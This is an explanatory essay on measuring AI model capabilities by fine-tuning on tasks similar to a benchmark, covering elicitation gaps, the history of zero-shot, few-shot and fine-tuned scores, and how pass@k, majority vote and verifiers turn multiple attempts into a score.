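# Fine-tuning on similar tasks as a way to measure what an AI model can do

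## What does it mean to fine-tune a model on similar tasks before testing it?

Fine-tuning on similar tasks means training a finished AI model a little further on problems that resemble those in a test before giving it the test. The model often scores higher than it would without the extra training, sometimes much higher, and people who measure AI systems disagree about what the higher score means. Some take it as the better estimate of what the model can do, while others object that the extra training has produced a different model. The disagreement matters most in safety testing, where a company or government wants to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and where a low score can count as a reason to release the model.

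### How training and prompting differ

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its output depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that follow, and adjusts the weights to make the right token slightly more probable. After trillions of these steps, the model can produce grammatical prose, recall facts, write programs and solve many problems, even though it was trained only to predict the next token.

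Fine-tuning continues a model's training in much the same way, but on a smaller, chosen set of data. *You probably don't want to fine-tune* (Couch, 2026) describes it as taking an intermediate draft of a model and feeding it more data, which shifts the weights. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate worked answers, called demonstrations, token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, a grader or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. RL therefore doesn't need someone who can write good answers, as SFT does, but it needs a way to score attempts and a model that sometimes gets something right, since a batch of attempts that all score zero contains nothing to reinforce.

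Developers normally fine-tune a model extensively before they release it, so that it follows instructions and declines harmful requests. When evaluators talk about fine-tuning a model before a test, they mean a further round aimed at that test.

Rounds of fine-tuning also differ in how much they change the model. Many people use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. For a model with 8 billion parameters, which might take up about 8 gigabytes on a laptop, Couch puts the size of the additional weights at tens of megabytes. LoRA costs less than training all the weights and is less prone to overfitting, which means memorizing the training examples instead of learning something that carries over to new ones. But it cannot change the model's behavior as broadly, so it is a poor way to teach new capabilities. Two evaluators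 could therefore both report a "fine-tuned score" for the same model after fine-tuning it in quite different ways.

Prompting does not change a model's weights. The prompt is the text that the model receives. It can contain only the question and instructions (zero-shot) or also include worked examples (few-shot, or n-shot for n examples). Any effect of the examples lasts only while they are in the prompt. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in 2023, compared putting knowledge into the prompt to taking an exam with open notes. He recommended fine-tuning for specialized tasks and styles, but thought it less reliable for recalling facts. If he was right, a little training on similar questions should help more on a test that requires an unusual procedure or answer format than on a test of obscure facts.

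### What a benchmark is, and which parts of it a model may train on

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers who build one often divide the tasks into three groups: training, development and test. The people running the test use the training tasks to update the model's weights, and the development tasks to try out prompts, fix broken tools and decide when to stop training. They hold back the test tasks until the end and calculate the reported score from those alone.

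This discipline is necessary because a score stops being informative once it has guided the preparation. Suppose an evaluator tries fifty prompts on the test items and reports only the best prompt's score. Some of that prompt's advantage will be luck with those items and will vanish on new ones. Training on the test items is worse, because the model can memorize the answers. Machine learning researchers call it contamination when test items or their answers appear in a model's training data, whether or not anyone intended it.

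"Similar tasks" are examples that resemble the test in format, skill or subject but do not include the test items. The obvious source is the benchmark's own training set. Evaluators can also write new examples or borrow them from a related benchmark, though these may resemble the test less closely. Similarity in format alone can matter a lot. If a test expects a single number and the model keeps writing a paragraph, the scoring program will mark correct answers wrong. A few hundred examples in the right format may fix that without improving the model's reasoning.

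Beth Barnes, founder of the evaluation organization METR, drew a related distinction in a podcast interview, AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024). She said that a benchmark is usually just a data set, whereas her group was thinking of something more like a protocol. Evaluators work through the development tasks until they have removed the model's spurious failures, those that do not reflect a real lack of ability. Then they run the test tasks and watch for signs that the measurement has still gone wrong. The host, Daniel Filan, described the approach as checking whether one can fine-tune and prompt a model into doing the task. On this view, the preparation is part of the measurement, and a score is incomplete without a description of it.

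### The score a model shows and the score it could reach

The distinction can be put exactly. Write *S*(*M*, *p*) for the score that a model *M* gets under a preparation *p*, where *p* covers the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and any extra training. A published result is the value of *S* for one particular *p*. The best score within reach is the highest value over some set *B* of preparations that a person could actually carry out:

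*C*(*M*, *B*) = the maximum of *S*(*M*, *p*) over all *p* in *B*

Elicitation is any effort to get closer to that maximum through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or training. Evaluators call the remaining distance the elicitation gap.

Leaving aside luck and contamination, every measured score is a lower bound on *C*. A high score shows that the model can do the tasks, but a low score may mean either that the model can't do them or that the evaluator prepared it badly. Safety arguments often rely on low scores. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises that are often used in safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe: that a model which does not demonstrate a capability in evaluations probably cannot cause harm with it, and that evaluators will notice precursor capabilities before the dangerous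 ones develop. Poor elicitation weakens both premises because it can hide the precursor as easily as the dangerous capability.

*C* is undefined until *B* is fixed. Adding preparations to *B* can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged. If *B* included unlimited training on unlimited data, a large model might score highly on almost any test, and *C* would mostly reflect how much training and data were allowed.

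### One model, four scores

In this hypothetical example, a benchmark has 200 test problems, each of which is to find the fault in an electronic circuit. An evaluator tests one model in four ways.

| Preparation | Do the weights change? | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and instructions only, one attempt | No | 44 | 22% |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt, one attempt | No | 70 | 35% |
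| No examples, 20 attempts, any correct one counts | No | 120 | 60% |
| Fine-tuned on 1,000 similar problems, one attempt | Yes | 116 | 58% |

Which of these is the model's capability? It depends on what the person asking wants to do with the answer.

A technician who types in a description of the fault and acts on the first reply should expect it to be right 22% of the time. If the software's maker has already written eight good examples into the prompt, that rises to 35% with no extra effort from the technician. To reach 60%, the technician needs 20 answers and a way to tell which are right, such as a test bench that checks each suggested repair in a few seconds. The test bench wouldn't help with the remaining 80 problems, because none of the 20 attempts at them worked.

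A repair company that sees the same kind of circuit every day and has 1,000 solved cases on file would care about the 58%. With 200 problems, the standard error on each figure is about 3.5 percentage points, so the 58% is statistically indistinguishable from the 60%. But the company would get the 58% on the first try, without a test bench.

Legal research offers a real example similar to the repair company. Scholars who study courts need large numbers of documents labeled, and many had turned to commercial models, mainly GPT-4, to do it. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Fine-tuning Large Language Models* describes Lawma, a version of the open-weight model Llama-3 that researchers fine-tuned on relatively few expert labels. Lawma significantly outperformed GPT-4 on more than 100 legal labeling tasks. Llama-3 and GPT-4 are old now, but a scholar who already has expert labels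 should still choose a model by looking at scores after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can change which of two models scores higher. If a rival model scored 30% on the circuit problems before fine-tuning and 50% after the same fine-tuning, it would beat the original model at first but lose to it afterwards. Which model a buyer should pick would then depend on whether they plan to fine-tune it.

When the tasks are steps in a cyberattack instead of circuit faults, the person asking is someone who wants to know how bad things could get rather than a customer, and the relevant preparations are those an attacker might use. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, stresses that the risk from the same model depends on whether its user is a beginner, an expert, a well-equipped organization or a state program, which may already have some of what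 it needs. Benchmarks usually measure whether a model can perform specific tasks, but the guide argues that tests for dangerous capabilities need to measure how that performance changes a credible path to harm. In the terms used above, each attacker has a different *B*. A beginner's might contain little more than typing in a question, while a state program could easily collect 1,000 examples.

None of the four numbers measures the worst case. The evaluator never gave the fine-tuned model 20 attempts or better tools, and either might have raised its score well above 60%.

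A scientist, unlike a user or an attacker, may use "capability" to mean what the model had already learned before the extra training. The 58% score doesn't show this, because it would be the same whether the training taught the model some circuit analysis or only got it to apply knowledge of circuits it already had.

### A bonus or a standard technique?

By 2024 evaluators were arguing about the role of fine-tuning on similar tasks in tests for dangerous capabilities. Some treat it as a bonus. They count fine-tuning in general among the core techniques of elicitation, along with basic tools and chain of thought (having the model write out its reasoning before it answers), because these can raise performance so much that a developer more or less has to use them. In their view, training specifically on tasks like those in the test goes beyond that minimum. A developer deserves credit for doing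 it, but a test without it can still be decent.

Part of the case for this leniency is that a developer can compensate for weak elicitation with a safety margin. Suppose a score of 50% on some test would mark a model as dangerous. A developer that tests its models without fine-tuning could set a threshold of 20% and run the full, expensive evaluation only on models that reach it. The invented model above, which scores 22% without fine-tuning, would get the full evaluation. With a threshold of 30% it would not, although fine-tuning on 1,000 examples would raise its score to 58%. The approach therefore works only if the margin is large enough. Its supporters concede that the gap between decent and excellent elicitation can be large and unpredictable, which makes a safe margin hard to choose.

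The opposing view is that training on similar tasks is an ordinary part of measuring what a model can do. Machine learning researchers have for years reported fine-tuned scores alongside zero-shot, few-shot and multiple-attempt scores, and an evaluator who never tries fine-tuning invites the suspicion of not wanting to find the model's maximum performance. People who hold this view accept that a general report on a model can reasonably leave out fine-tuned scores to reflect what users will experience, but they doubt that this reasoning applies to safety. Some companies let customers fine-tune models whose weights are secret, and anyone who stole the weights could train the model however they liked. Evaluators still use task-specific fine-tuning less than its advocates want. A commenter on *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee's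 appeal for such tests, laments that it is "still not the norm".

People who would require fine-tuning on similar tasks need to say how much data an evaluator should use and how closely it should resemble the test. Otherwise, "fine-tune on similar tasks" could describe many different measurements, and enough training might raise a model's score on any test. For example, a model trained on a billion tokens of virology papers would probably do much better on a virology exam, perhaps even if the same papers had been in its pretraining data. People who call this fine-tuning a bonus already treat some other fine-tuning as essential, so they need to say where one ends and the other begins, since training examples can resemble a test to any degree.

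## Where did zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned scores come from?

In 2018, researchers who fine-tuned language models rarely had to decide how closely their training examples could resemble the test, because the main benchmarks came with their own training sets and teams routinely used them. Over the next three years, leading papers began to report scores without any task training. Most of the score labels in today's model reports come from that change.

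### One fine-tuned model for each task

The best-known benchmark of the period was GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation). Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled it from nine English data sets on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. The training sets ranged from 634 examples to about 393,000. Teams could prepare their systems however they liked. They then uploaded their systems' answers to the test questions to a website, which scored the answers and ranked the systems on a public leaderboard.

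GLUE's rules did not require fine-tuning, but fine-tuning a pretrained model soon proved the best way to climb the leaderboard. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, introduced the OpenAI model now known as GPT-1. They pretrained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books and then fine-tuned it separately for each task. To do this they added a layer that turns the model's final internal state into a probability for each possible label, and adjusted the weights to maximize

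*L*₃ = *L*₂ + 0.5 × *L*₁

where *L*₂ is the log probability of the correct labels and *L*₁ is the ordinary next-token objective from pretraining, computed on the same examples. They kept the second term because it helped the fine-tuned model on new examples. Three passes through the training data were enough for most tasks. GPT-1 scored 72.8 on GLUE, against a previous best of 68.9.

Later in 2018, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) reported in *BERT* that a Google model scored 80.5 on GLUE. For each GLUE task, they tried four learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights) and kept the one that did best on the development set. The larger version of BERT was sometimes unstable when fine-tuned on small data sets, so they restarted it several times with the examples in a different order and again kept the best run. In the notation introduced earlier, they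 were looking for the maximum of *S*(*M*, *p*) over a small set of preparations. This took little compute, since anyone starting from the pretrained model could reproduce every result in the paper within an hour on one of Google's specialized processors.

By 2018, fine-tuning on similar tasks, in addition to a benchmark's own training set, was a recognized way to raise a score. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers fine-tuned BERT on a related task with plenty of data, then fine-tuned it again on a target task with little.

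GLUE was a hard test for little more than a year. By July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, above the estimate of 87.1 for non-expert humans. Wang and colleagues replaced it with SuperGLUE, a set of eight harder tasks. They accepted only tasks that already had public training data, and the training sets ranged from 250 to about 101,000 examples.

A score from this period therefore measured a pretrained model together with the training set and tuning used. People often read it more broadly. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), which criticizes such readings, describes GLUE and SuperGLUE as having become "a general marker of progress" for the field. Training data were also known to contain accidental clues. In some sentence-pair data sets, a classifier that read only one sentence of each pair could do well. Concerned about this, Wang and colleagues trained two such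 classifiers and tested them on the diagnostic questions they had written for GLUE, where both scored near chance. A model fine-tuned on thousands of examples can easily pick up such clues, and they will usually work on the test set too if it came from the same source.

### GPT-2 and scores without task training

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, reported something different for GPT-2, which had more than ten times as many parameters as GPT-1. They reasoned that web pages contain demonstrations of many tasks. For example, a writer might quote a French phrase and then give the English. A model that gets good enough at predicting such pages should therefore learn some translation without a labeled data set.

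They therefore tested GPT-2 with its weights unchanged. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, it scored 55 F1, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. That matched or beat three of four baseline systems trained on more than 127,000 question-answer pairs, but was far below the human score of 89, which a fine-tuned BERT system was approaching. To get summaries, they put "TL;DR:" after a news article. Removing that hint lowered the average score by 6.4 points, but even with it the summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article.

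OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the model could do such tasks "without task-specific training". This was accurate in that the model's weights were not trained for each task. The paper called this setting "zero-shot", but its translation prompts included pairs of English and French sentences, and its prompts for factual questions included sample questions with answers. Most people would now call both of these few-shot.

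Radford and his colleagues called GPT-2's zero-shot scores a baseline and wrote that "it is not clear where the ceiling is with finetuning". They planned to find out by fine-tuning the model on GLUE and other benchmarks.

### GPT-3 and the four settings

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) clarified the terms by placing four settings on a spectrum, ordered by how much task-specific data each one uses. Fine-tuning typically used thousands to hundreds of thousands of labeled examples. A few-shot prompt held as many worked examples as would fit, usually 10 to 100 within GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. One-shot allowed one example and a description of the task, and zero-shot allowed only the description.

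"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" treated one-shot separately because people often explain a task to each other with a single example. It said zero-shot could be "unfairly hard". Someone who knows athletics well may still not know what columns to include when asked to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash".

OpenAI tested GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on dozens of data sets in the few-shot, one-shot and zero-shot settings, but did not fine-tune it. Brown and colleagues wrote that GPT-3 could be fine-tuned in principle, but they left that to future work because they were interested in performance without task-specific training. Every fine-tuned score in the paper's comparisons therefore comes from another model.

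| Task | GPT-3 zero-shot | GPT-3 one-shot | GPT-3 few-shot | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 60.5 (T5-11B+SSM) |
| Natural Questions (facts from Wikipedia) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 36.6 (T5-11B+SSM) |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 (best known) |
| SuperGLUE average | – | – | 71.8 | 69.0 (BERT-Large), 89.0 (best known) |

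T5-11B+SSM is an 11-billion-parameter Google model with extra pretraining aimed at question answering. For SuperGLUE, the team submitted only few-shot answers to the test server.

GPT-3 beat the fine-tuned T5 on TriviaQA without seeing any examples, but on DROP it lost to the best fine-tuned system by more than 50 points. This roughly fits Sanders's rule of thumb that training matters less for recalling facts and more for unusual procedures. I would not rely on this pattern, because the models in each row differ in size and design as well as in preparation, and because GPT-3 lost on Natural Questions, which also tests facts.

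Another GPT-3 result shows how much of a score can come from making the format clear. In LAMBADA, a model must predict the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that the next word must be the last, so a language model also gives weight to words that would continue the sentence. GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot. Brown and colleagues then recast the task as filling in a blank and put several solved examples in the prompt, which raised the score to 86.4%. With only one example in the new format, GPT-3 scored 72.5%, lower than zero-shot, perhaps because one example was too few for the model to recognize the pattern.

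The SuperGLUE results give some idea of how much prompt examples help compared with more training data. GPT-3 was given 32 examples per task. BERT-Large was trained on about 125,000, and a stronger version called BERT++ was first trained on roughly 500,000 more from two similar data sets. Those extra examples improved performance about as much as giving GPT-3 eight examples in its prompt instead of one. But GPT-3 was about 500 times larger than BERT-Large, so the results are weak evidence of what either method would do for the same model.

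### MMLU, a test without a large training set

Once models could do tasks without being trained on them, benchmark designers no longer had to supply training data. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Of its 15,908 questions, only five per subject are for use as prompt examples, 1,540 are for choosing settings, and the rest are the test.

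"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" deliberately left out a large training set, because it was meant to measure what a model had learned in pretraining. The paper also argues that practice questions are a poor way to learn a subject. For example, fewer than 5,000 questions from the American multistate bar exam were available, and nobody could plausibly learn all of the law from those. RoBERTa, a model with 125 million parameters, scored 32.8% on professional law after fine-tuning on about 2,000 additional law questions, where guessing gets 25%. Further pretraining on 1.6 million summaries of legal cases, followed by fine-tuning, raised the score only to 36.1%. RoBERTa is very small, though, and a larger model might have made better use of the same questions.

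The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, averaged about 37.7% on MMLU zero-shot and 43.9% few-shot. The top score in the paper was 48.9%, from *UnifiedQA* (2020), an 11-billion-parameter T5 model fine-tuned on a range of earlier question-answering data sets. Hendrycks and colleagues did not train it further for MMLU. MMLU later became a standard benchmark for reporting few-shot scores, but in one of its first published results, a model fine-tuned on similar tasks scored highest.

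It is hard to say how much of the win came from fine-tuning, since T5 and GPT-3 also had different pretraining. When Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on UnifiedQA's multiple-choice questions plus MMLU's own small development sets, it reached only 32.4%, and two smaller models stayed within three points of chance. The same kind of training data evidently helped some models much more than others. *UnifiedQA* contains a cleaner comparison, in which two models got the same final training on a target data set. The one that had already trained on other question sets beat plain T5 by 1% to 13%.

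Computer vision had a convention between prompting and fine-tuning called a linear probe, in which researchers freeze a model and train only a simple classifier on the features it computes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to text, and reported both zero-shot and linear-probe scores for it on 27 data sets. For the zero-shot score, the researchers described each category in words and took the description that best matched the image. A linear probe uses labeled examples, as fine-tuning does, but because the model is frozen, a high score means that its features already held the information needed to tell the categories apart.

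### Two problems with few-shot comparisons

Few-shot scores often depended on more labeled examples than the name suggests. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) points out that earlier work had used large labeled sets to choose the wording of prompts and the training settings. A researcher might try many prompts on thousands of labeled questions, pick the best, and report a result with, say, 16 examples. In a milder case, the GPT-3 team used a separate development set, where one existed, to choose how many examples to put in the prompt.

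The paper tested two ways to choose a prompt when the evaluator has only the few examples and must use them for selection too. Cross-validation sets aside some of the examples and checks how well each prompt does on them when the model is given the rest. Minimum description length picks the prompt with which the model best predicts the examples' answers as it sees them one after another. Both methods did only slightly better than picking a prompt at random, and much worse than selection with a large held-out set. For ADAPET, a leading few-shot method that updates the model's weights, choosing the training settings using only the few examples lowered its performance by 2–10% across eight tasks. The choices were also erratic, and often worse than random ones.

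This undermines the claim that the model needed only a few examples, though it doesn't make the old few-shot scores wrong as measures of what a model could do. It also makes a comparison with fine-tuning unfair if only the few-shot scores relied on thousands of extra labels.

The other problem is model size. GPT-3's few-shot scores were reported alongside those of fine-tuned models many times smaller, so nobody could tell how much of a difference came from the method and how much from the model. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023) compared fine-tuning and few-shot prompting at equal model size. Without that control, even a large gap in either direction is weak evidence about whether a particular model would gain from fine-tuning.

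### Why fine-tuned scores left general reports

For a while, fine-tuned scores appeared alongside zero-shot and few-shot scores. Then developers began to sell general-purpose chat models, especially after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and fine-tuned scores largely disappeared from their general reports. There were several plausible reasons for this, some of which were already present in the papers of 2020.

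One reason is that the product had changed. BERT users expected to fine-tune it and ended up with a separate model for each task, whereas chat model users all type their requests into one set of weights. Scores from fifty fine-tuned copies would describe models that hardly any customer uses.

The general training of chat models also does part of what task training used to do. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many kinds of request paired with good responses, makes a model much more likely to answer in the requested form. GPT-3 needed examples to show it that the answer on LAMBADA should be a single final word, but a chat model can be given that as an instruction.

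Newer benchmarks also made the old practice of fine-tuning harder. MMLU has no large training set, and Hendrycks and colleagues expected more tests like it. They thought designers could cover far more subjects if they didn't have to collect thousands of training questions for each, and that a model that never trains on a benchmark can't learn the accidental clues in its training set. Brown and colleagues had made similar complaints about fine-tuning, and added that it could make comparisons with people unfair, since people don't usually need thousands of examples to learn a language task.

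These are good reasons to leave fine-tuned scores out of a product description. But they don't settle the best a model can do with fine-tuning, the question Radford and his colleagues left open for GPT-2.

The change also altered what "zero-shot" means in practice. When GPT-3 was tested zero-shot, it had only been pretrained. A chat model tested zero-shot has also been fine-tuned extensively, and some of that fine-tuning may have used problems very like those in the test. Because the label describes only the prompt, two models with the same "zero-shot" score may have had very different amounts of training on similar problems. This is one reason some researchers now propose giving every model the same fine-tuning before comparing them.

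### What reports give in 2026

Recent reports specify attempts, sampling and software more often than a training set. Google's *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3.5 Flash gives pass@1 scores unless it notes otherwise, meaning that only the model's first answer to each question counts. "Single attempt" rules out majority voting and running several lines of work in parallel. Google used default sampling settings and averaged several trials on small benchmarks to reduce noise. It ran the tests through its ordinary API under the released model's name, so the scores describe the model that customers get.

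Google's *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3 Deep Think follows much the same rules, and also treats the amount of reasoning as a separate setting. For models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Google by default uses results at the maximum reasoning setting available. It mostly relies on scores those companies published themselves, so the columns of a single table can come from evaluators who use different methods.

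Developers still use the older labels when they test base models, which have had pretraining but no instruction tuning. *No Second Run* (2026), a November report on a model called 801-30B-A3B, gives zero-shot scores for the base model on every benchmark except BBH, which has three examples in the prompt, and AGIEval-EN, which has five. A separate comparison covers general abilities after supervised fine-tuning. This is close to the old practice of reporting scores with and without fine-tuning, except that the model is fine-tuned for general use rather than for each test.

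The same report treats one competitor, Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, differently. The model followed instructions poorly, so its scores depended heavily on the prompt and the scoring rules. The evaluators therefore tried several configurations and reported the highest score on each benchmark. Some of the advantage Gemma gets from this elicitation by search will be luck.

Researchers are still studying even how many examples to put in a prompt. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) describe the evaluation of language models as "largely pre-scientific". They compared choices on eight aspects of testing base models, using 26 small models and 80 tasks in four languages. By their criteria, a good setup gives scores that rise steadily during training, are clearly above chance and rank models consistently. Using several prompts helped throughout,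 but the best way to pose a task depended on the model's size.

For models that act as agents, the software around the model can matter as much as the prompt. In June, R&D World (2026) compiled a table of scores from the companies' own documents. It lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, "with Codex CLI", the OpenAI coding tool that ran the model. On the same test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 88.0 and its Fable 5 scored 84.3, although they have the same weights. Fable 5 has a safety classifier that sometimes hands a task to an older model, Opus 4.8, partway through.

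## How are multiple attempts scored, and how do they combine with examples and fine-tuning?

A language model usually picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has computed, so it can answer the same question differently each time. An evaluator who collects several answers needs a rule for turning them into a score. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, which assumes a judge who can always pick out a correct answer. Majority vote submits the most common answer and needs no judge. Best-of-n submits whichever of n attempts a selector ranks highest, so the score depends on how well the selector recognizes correct answers.

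### Pass@k and its estimator

Scoring a system on whether it succeeds within a set number of attempts became common in programming, where a computer can check an answer by running it. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that turns pseudocode into programs. Its top translation worked 25.6% of the time, and its success rate rose to 44.7% when it could compile up to 100 candidates to find one that passed the tests.

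The obvious way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts at each problem and see whether any succeeds, but the result is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed making a larger number of attempts, *n*, counting the correct ones, *c*, and calculating

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Imagine drawing *k* of the *n* attempts at random. There are C(*n*, *k*) possible draws, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of them contain only wrong answers. The fraction is therefore the chance that all *k* fail. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this figure over its problems.

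Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and gets 3 right. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to draw five attempts, and 21 of them contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

The formula is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the true chance that all *k* fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The number of correct attempts equals *i* with probability C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*i*). Since C(*n* − *i*, *k*) × C(*n*, *i*) / C(*n*, *k*) = C(*n* − *k*, *i*), the expected value of the fraction is

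Σ C(*n* − *k*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*i*) = (1 − *p*)^*k* × Σ C(*n* − *k*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*−*i*) = (1 − *p*)^*k*

where *i* runs from 0 to *n* − *k*. The last sum adds up every possible outcome of *n* − *k* attempts, so it equals 1.

The simpler method of estimating *p* as 3/10 and calculating 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83 gives scores that are too low on average, because it amounts to drawing with replacement, which can pick the same failed attempt twice. If *p* really is 0.3, the true pass@5 is 0.83. Over many repeats of the 10-attempt experiment, the simpler method would average about 0.76 and the estimator 0.83. Any single estimate, such as the 0.92 above, can still be well off.

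*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that the formula assumes independent attempts and an *n* that is reasonably large relative to *k*. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts for values of *k* up to 100. *Beyond Pass@k* criticizes evaluators who set *n* to the number of test cases run on a single program. A program that passes 3 of 10 tests is one failed attempt, but the formula would then count it as three successes.

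A benchmark's average pass@1 also isn't enough to calculate pass@100. Chen and colleagues give three example problems on which their model's chances of success per attempt were 90%, 17% and 0.5%, an average of 36%. With 100 attempts, it would almost certainly solve the first two and would have a 39% chance of solving the third, for an average of 80%. If the chance were 36% on every problem, 100 attempts would almost certainly solve all three. Pass@k at large *k* therefore depends mostly on how many problems the model almost never solves, which is why some RL studies, including *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), use it to estimate the limits of a model's ability.

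### Choosing an answer without a perfect judge

Majority vote works when a model's correct answers agree and its wrong answers differ from one another. If four of the seven wrong attempts in the same set of 10 share one answer and the other three all differ, the vote selects that wrong answer by four votes to three, even though the problem's estimated pass@5 is 0.92. More attempts won't help if these proportions reflect the model's real tendencies, since 1,000 attempts would split roughly 400 to 300. If all seven wrong answers had been different, the correct one would have won with three votes.

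Taking a majority vote over many attempts often raises a model's score on school mathematics. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) gave Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, eight worked examples that included the reasoning. They sampled 40 solutions to each problem and took a majority vote on only the final answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, PaLM's score rose from 56.5% for a single answer to 74.4%, without any fine-tuning. A much weaker model, UL2, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. This kind of vote counts matching answers, so it doesn't work for code, because two correct programs rarely have the same text.

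A selector can do better by looking at the whole solution. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K and trained a model called a verifier to pick the best attempt. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 7,500 training problems and had it write 100 solutions to each. They then trained the verifier to predict whether each solution's final answer was right. On the test, they generated 100 new solutions to each problem and submitted the one the verifier scored highest. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

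With a 6-billion-parameter model, however, the score rose only up to about 400 attempts per problem. It then fell, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier mistakes for a correct one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) argues more generally that extra attempts can make up for a verifier rejecting a correct answer but not for it accepting a wrong one, because the search stops once an answer is accepted.

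Scores can be much higher when a perfect judge picks the answer than when a real selector does. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of harder word problems. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When voting or a reward model (a model that scores answers) chose the answer, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

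Brown, Juravsky and colleagues read 105 of the model's correct-answer solutions to GSM8K problems and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them, which suggests that most of its rare correct answers were not lucky guesses. This is less reassuring for a very weak model. Pythia-160M, which has only 160 million parameters, went from 0.27% on MATH with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Luck probably accounts for some of that increase, because a model with 10,000 tries can sometimes guess an answer that is a short number.

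### Codex, with and without training on similar problems

The paper by Chen and colleagues at OpenAI is especially useful here because it varies both the number of attempts and the fine-tuning on one benchmark, HumanEval. The team wrote the benchmark's 164 programming problems by hand to reduce the risk of contamination. Each problem gives the model a function's name and a description of what it should do, and unit tests (short automatic checks) determine whether the model's code works.

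A GPT model with 12 billion parameters solved none of them on the first attempt. The team then fine-tuned GPT models on 159 gigabytes of Python files from the code-sharing site GitHub to make Codex. The 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. (The paper's results table gives 72.3% for 100 attempts, perhaps because of different sampling settings.)

Much of the code on GitHub looks nothing like HumanEval problems, so the team also built a training set of problems that resemble them. They collected 10,000 problems from programming contests and interview-practice sites, and about 40,000 more from functions in open-source projects. They discarded any that Codex failed in all 100 attempts, because those were probably ambiguous or too hard. They put the rest in HumanEval's format and fine-tuned Codex on them. The resulting model, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of HumanEval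 problems with one attempt and 77.5% with 100.

Retrying added about 41 points to Codex's score, and fine-tuning on similar problems added 9 to its first-attempt score. But the 41 points depend on running HumanEval's own unit tests on every attempt. When the team instead submitted the one attempt out of 100 to which Codex-S assigned the highest average log probability per token, Codex-S solved 44.5% of the problems, 7 points more than with a single attempt. Without tests, fine-tuning would have raised the score more than this way of using 100 attempts.

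Codex-S beat Codex by an average of 6.5 percentage points across model sizes with one attempt, and by 15.1 with 100. An evaluator who compared only first attempts would have missed more than half of the gain measured with 100 attempts.

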